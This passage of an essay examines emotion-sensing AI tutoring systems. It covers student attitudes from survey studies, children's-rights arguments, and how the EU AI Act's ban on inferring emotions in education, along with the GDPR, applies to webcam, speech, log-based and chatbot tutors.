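The researchers also described six ethical concerns and had each student choose the more worrying one in every possible pair, for a total of 15 choices per student. Across all students, they could choose each concern up to 660 times.

| Concern | Wins | Estimated strength |
|---|---|---|
| No choice about whether and how the technology is used (autonomy) | 515 | 0.39 |
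| No control over private information (privacy) | 462 | 0.27 |
| Not knowing how it evaluates attention and emotions (transparency) | 269 | 0.09 |
| It doesn't help students learn | 261 | 0.09 |
| It misjudges when students need help (accuracy) | 248 | 0.08 |
| It treats students unequally (fairness) | 240 | 0.08 |

The wins add up to 1,995 although the students made only 1,980 choices, an error too small to matter. The strengths come from the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that students pick concern A over concern B is A's strength divided by the sum of the two. Students should therefore pick autonomy over privacy 59% of the time (0.39 / (0.39 + 0.27)) and over transparency 81% of the time. They should pick it over any of the bottom four concerns about four times in five, although Han and colleagues take its 39% share of the total strength as a sign that no concern completely overshadows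 the rest.

When students rated 18 specific worries, the lack of consent and the lack of an opt-out ranked highest. Students also worried more about teachers and others learning how they felt than about a data breach, so keeping the data secure would not by itself address many of their concerns.

The students' comments partly explain this. One student expected to have to "act and force myself to look more attentive", which would be distracting in itself. An autistic student wrote that their unusual facial expressions and eye contact would attract unnecessary attention. A third student liked the hints but wanted the system to ask before giving one.

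#### What the scenarios can't show

Nobody in this experiment used a tutor. Students who only imagine a camera monitoring their faces may dislike it more than students who have forgotten about the camera by the second week, or less than students whom the tutor has wrongly interrupted all term. They also can't weigh the monitoring against its benefits, because they haven't had a tutor's help with a hard problem. The participants were adults, so the experiment shows little about 13-year-olds.

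The design probably exaggerates the effect of disclosure. The videos without sensing always came first, which made it easier for students to notice what had changed, and some of the statements they rated mentioned being observed. But ratings also fell for the statements about enjoyment and ease of learning, which didn't mention observation.

The experiment has another limit that matters for the law. The first two videos didn't explain how the system knew that a student needed help, so the experiment compares disclosing the sensing with not mentioning it, rather than comparing cameras with activity logs. Han and colleagues recommend using time on task and answers as a less intrusive source of data, which sounds sensible, but they didn't ask students how they would feel about software inferring boredom from their mistakes.

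They also recommend asking for consent repeatedly, for instance at the start of a difficult task, instead of once at enrolment. This would let a student accept monitoring during practice and refuse it on a bad day. But a prompt before every task adds interruptions, and people stop reading a question they see too often. An always-visible switch for turning monitoring on or off might work better.

#### Making feelings visible online

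There is a reasonable case for sharing emotions in online classes, where a teacher may see only small faces or none at all. Corza-Vargas, Martinez-Maldonado and colleagues (2024) explored the idea in *Students’ Ethical, Privacy, Design, and Cultural Perspectives on Visualizing Cognitive-Affective States*, with 12 computer science students on an online programme at Mexico's national university. In 60- to 90-minute interviews, the students described how they felt during classes, sketched ways of displaying their states to themselves or their teachers, and discussed privacy, ethics and culture.

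Corza-Vargas and colleagues concluded that the six basic emotions, such as anger and disgust, don't capture the states that students think matter in an online class, and that mixtures of thought and feeling would suit better. This affects consent too, because a student can't sensibly agree to share her state with a teacher until she knows which labels the software might give her. The group had only 12 people, ten of them men, and all had some knowledge of AI, so their views are more useful for finding questions than for estimating what students in general would accept. The paper also notes that students tend to be protective of their personal data but often act otherwise, which is another reason not to treat Han and colleagues' ratings as predictions of what students would do.

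### Children's rights

Andrew McStay, who wrote the Digital Futures Commission essay on automated empathy, thinks critics are wrong to concentrate on bad science. If the problem with emotion recognition is that a frown can mean several things, a company can offer to fix it by collecting more data, such as who else is in the room, the child's history, and how people in her region express themselves. The criticism then leads to closer monitoring. He objects instead that children need some mental and emotional reserve, a part of their lives that nobody monitors, and that a more accurate detector would leave them less of it.

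McStay also objects to systems that report only averages for a class. Suppliers argue that such figures identify nobody, but he replies that a group can have a claim to privacy too, and that children who know a camera is assessing the class may still censor themselves. These objections also apply to using detectors only to find boring pages. That use seems much milder to me than keeping a record for each child, particularly if the detectors work from logs, but students should still know about it.

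The main legal text behind his argument is General Comment No. 25, which the UN Committee on the Rights of the Child issued in 2021 to explain how the children's rights convention applies online. The Committee treats emotion analytics as a possible interference with privacy and freedom of thought. Most rules about emotion and AI concern reading feelings, but the Committee also asks governments to ensure that automated systems are not "used to affect or influence children's behaviour or emotions".

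Taken literally, the sentence in the general comment would rule out a cartoon that cheers a child up. It is presumably meant to cover more harmful practices, since it goes on to mention limiting children's opportunities or development. It addresses the right subject but is too broad to apply as a rule for tutoring systems. General comments also guide governments and don't bind companies directly.

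### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act bans anyone from marketing, supplying or using AI systems "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and education institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025. Companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

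Two days after the ban took effect, the European Commission published the guidelines that most readers now rely on, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*. In its announcement, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025), the Commission acknowledged that the guidelines aren't binding and that the EU's Court of Justice has the final word.

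The Commission interprets "education institutions" broadly, to include public and private institutions, students of any age, and online lessons. The ban does not apply to an adult who learns Spanish at home with an app that infers emotions from her face, but it does apply if her college requires her to use the app.

The exceptions are narrow. The safety exception covers only threats to life and health. The medical exception covers uses such as helping an autistic student understand other people's emotions, and therapeutic uses need a certified medical device. The Commission rules out assessing students' wellbeing, motivation or satisfaction with their learning, so a tutor can't qualify for an exception by claiming to relieve distress.

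#### Whether boredom and confusion count

The Act's preamble gives examples of emotions, including happiness, anger, embarrassment and satisfaction, but not boredom, confusion or frustration. The list isn't exhaustive, and the Commission wants the term read broadly. The Commission's examples of banned uses include inferring students' interest and attention and measuring employees' boredom. Researchers may not agree that confusion is an emotion, but a developer would be unwise to rely on that in court. The Act treats fatigue as a physical state, so a tutoring system could in principle lawfully detect that a student is tired but not that she is bored, even though the two can look much the same on camera.

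Under the Act, inferring from a smile or a frown that somebody is happy or angry is emotion recognition, but merely detecting the expression is not. Feng and colleagues' method therefore counts as emotion recognition. Describing a student's face in words might be lawful on its own, but the language model then uses the description to infer what she feels.

#### Whether the ban stops at biometric data

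The ban in Article 5(1)(f) refers to "AI systems to infer emotions" without mentioning biometric data, which the Act defines as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. On a plain reading, the ban could include a detector that uses only wrong answers. Another article defines an "emotion recognition system" as one that works from biometric data, but the ban doesn't use that term.

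The European Commission nevertheless limits the ban to biometric data, to match the Act's other rules on emotion recognition. The Dutch data protection authority had already described the ban that way in a 2024 consultation, which the American privacy group EPIC (2024) quoted in its response. Kupiec, in *Teaching without emotions*, a legal analysis of the ban in schools, agrees that it doesn't cover inferring emotions from text. The Commission's reading therefore applies in practice unless the Court of Justice decides otherwise.

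The meaning of "biometric" is less settled. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, uses the word only for data that can identify a person uniquely, but the AI Act drops that condition. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* points out that, according to the Act's preamble, its definition should also be read in the light of the GDPR's. If a court took the narrower meaning, many tutoring systems with cameras might fall outside the Act's ban, because students have usually logged in and the software doesn't need to recognise their faces. The Commission uses the wider meaning, which fits the ban far better because the ban mentions emotions and not identity.

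### Four tutors under the ban

The answers below assume that a school in the EU requires students to use the tutor and that the Commission's reading is right.

| Tutor | What it infers feelings from | Does the ban apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Webcam tutor | Facial expressions | Yes |
| Speech-based tutor | Pitch, loudness and speaking rate | Almost certainly |
| The same tutor, using a transcript | The words alone | Probably not |
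| Log-based detector | Answers, hints and time taken | Probably not |
| Chatbot | Typed messages | No |

I doubt that a webcam tutor could avoid the ban on emotion recognition by deleting its reading of a learner's frown after using it to pick a hint. In the tutor's defence, its developer could cite the Commission, which allows emotion recognition in role-play exercises, such as training for actors, if the results can't affect anyone's grades. Kupiec says more generally that the ban applies only where an inference can affect a learner's legal or factual situation. But an actor in training is practising expressions, so reading them is part of the lesson, and a learner studying fractions isn't. The Commission's example of the language app that a college requires contains no exemption for results that stay inside the app, and a hint or an easier problem changes the learner's situation.

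For speech, tone of voice and words need to be considered separately. UNC-ITSPOKE, a physics tutor that responds to students who sound unsure, would probably fall under the ban if it relied on tone of voice, assuming that uncertainty counts as an emotion. A child who tells iTalk2Learn "this is tricky" conveys the same information in words, and a tutor that uses only the words is close to one that reads text. The developer would still have to ensure that the component estimating the child's feelings never used the sound of her voice. That may be hard with a single model that takes in audio directly, because it can respond to tone even if no one intended it to. The Future of Privacy Forum considers it unclear how the ban applies to systems that can infer emotions only as a secondary function.

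A log-based detector is also prohibited if it uses the rhythm of a student's keystrokes, because the Commission counts the way someone types as biometric, along with eye movements and heartbeat. One that uses mouse movements may be prohibited too. A detector can use the fractions student's two wrong answers. It can probably also use her forty-second pause, since that records how long she took over a sum and not how her fingers moved, but the Commission gives no example that settles it.

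The Commission says the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from something other than biometric data. That clearly includes the chatbot's use of typed messages, although the Commission's own example is a slightly different case, software that judges the tone of an article.

A university may use software to track where students look during an online exam, because that infers no emotion, but it may not use the same software to detect anxiety. GazeTutor tracks gaze in order to catch wandering attention, and the Commission lists inferring students' attention among the banned uses of emotion recognition. Selling GazeTutor to European schools would therefore be risky, even if the seller argued that it detects only where a student is looking.

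### Manipulation and age

A tutoring system that is not covered by the emotion ban still has to comply with two others. Article 5(1)(a) bans AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort what people do. Article 5(1)(b) bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability because of their age, disability or social or economic situation. The second ban doesn't require deception, so an openly exploitative product for children could break it.

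Both bans apply only if the system causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to, and most steering falls far short of that. A false heartbeat or a cartoon character that claims to get frustrated with fractions is deceptive, but a learner who works a little harder because of it hasn't suffered significant harm. *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, gives the example of scams that target older people and cost them money. A homework app that kept an anxious child up past midnight by playing on her fear of failing might meet this threshold. The bans protect students from the most harmful products, but they don't settle whether a tutor may try to cheer students up without telling them.

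### Duties that don't apply yet

The Act also has a "high-risk" category for systems that are legal but must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, accuracy and human oversight. Emotion recognition from biometric data is high-risk wherever it isn't banned, so this category covers the app that the adult uses at home for Spanish. It also covers AI that evaluates learning outcomes in education institutions, including when the results help to steer the learning process. Many log-based tutors do this when they mark an answer and choose the next problem, so they would be high-risk whether or not they estimate feelings.

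None of these duties binds a tutor yet. They were due in August 2026, but in the middle of that year the EU amended the Act and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for these uses (European Parliament Research, *AI Act*, 2025, updated October 2026). One reason was that the technical standards explaining how to comply weren't ready. The first was published only in October 2026. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the changes were largely cosmetic and mainly gave Brussels more time. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are excessive, which a delay doesn't fix. For at least another year, schools can buy their students log-based tutors that no one has had to assess under these rules.

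The amendment did not change the start date of the emotion ban. The Act's penalties for banned practices took effect in August 2025, and general enforcement began in August 2026. Since then, anyone using a lawful emotion recognition system has also had to tell the people exposed to it. Like the ban, this duty covers only biometric systems. The GDPR sets out what a school using a log-based detector has to tell students.

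#### Data protection law goes further

The GDPR covers all personal data, not only faces and voices. The Future of Privacy Forum describes a 2022 case in which Hungary's data protection authority found that Budapest Bank had broken the law by using AI to analyse emotions in recorded calls, and ordered the bank to stop. The authority treated the voice data as ordinary personal data. It also wanted the bank to weigh employees' weaker position separately, and students could make a similar argument.

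The GDPR also requires personal data to be accurate enough for its purpose. Kupiec thinks it will be hard for emotion recognition to meet this requirement even where the AI Act permits it, because nobody can check an inference about an inner feeling. A log-based detector has the same weakness. If most frustration alarms are wrong, a file that lists the lessons in which a student "was frustrated" is mostly false. Storing "30% likely to be frustrated" would be more accurate, and deleting the estimate once the tutor has chosen a hint would be better still.

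#### Outside the EU

Rules elsewhere are looser or older. As of 2022, the UK had no specific law on profiling children's emotions, according to the Digital Futures Commission essay, although its data protection law closely resembles the EU's. In 2021 the Council of Europe, a human rights body with many more members than the EU, called for strict limits and bans on emotion recognition in education and at work. The American Children's Online Privacy Protection Act of 1998 relied on parental consent and covered only children under 13, so in its original form it would not have covered the fractions student, who is a few months too old. Corza-Vargas and colleagues hoped that studies like theirs would help Latin American regulators write their own laws.

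### Sensing and steering

A European school can't require students to use MathBuddy while it reads their faces. If its developers removed the webcam, the ban would no longer apply, and the tutor could still classify a student's mood from her messages and choose its tone accordingly. It might make more mistakes, but it would steer her just as much.

Restricting the ban to biometric data therefore addresses only part of the objection to sensing, and none of the other objections. There are still decent reasons for the restriction. Students choose what they type but can't easily control their facial expressions, and a camera also records their skin colour, their bedroom and other people in it. Tutoring systems keep logs anyway, and a ban on inferring feelings from them would be hard to enforce, because it is useful for any tutor to know that a student has got a question wrong twice and stopped,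 whatever the tutor concludes about her mood.

But typed messages can reveal more than a face does. A student who tells a chatbot that she can't concentrate because her parents are separating has disclosed something no webcam could detect, and she may have thought she was just explaining a late answer. The line also doesn't fit the best argument for the ban. Kupiec argues that the ban rests mainly on the school's power over its students and only secondarily on weak science, so more accurate detectors wouldn't undermine it. I think he is right about the purpose, but a school has the same power over a student whether it infers her boredom from her face or from her answers.

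A rule on steering would have to govern what the tutor does with its estimate of a student's emotions. It could require suppliers to publish the emotional states a tutor is designed to produce and the evidence that those states help, and require schools to offer the same lessons with emotional adjustments switched off. Both requirements would apply whatever sensor the tutor uses. They would also address the wish for a choice, which mattered most to the students in Han and colleagues' study. A ban on cameras makes one choice for every student. In a compulsory lesson, that may well be better than asking for consent when students can't freely refuse, but it gives them no say over a tutor that infers emotions from their typing.
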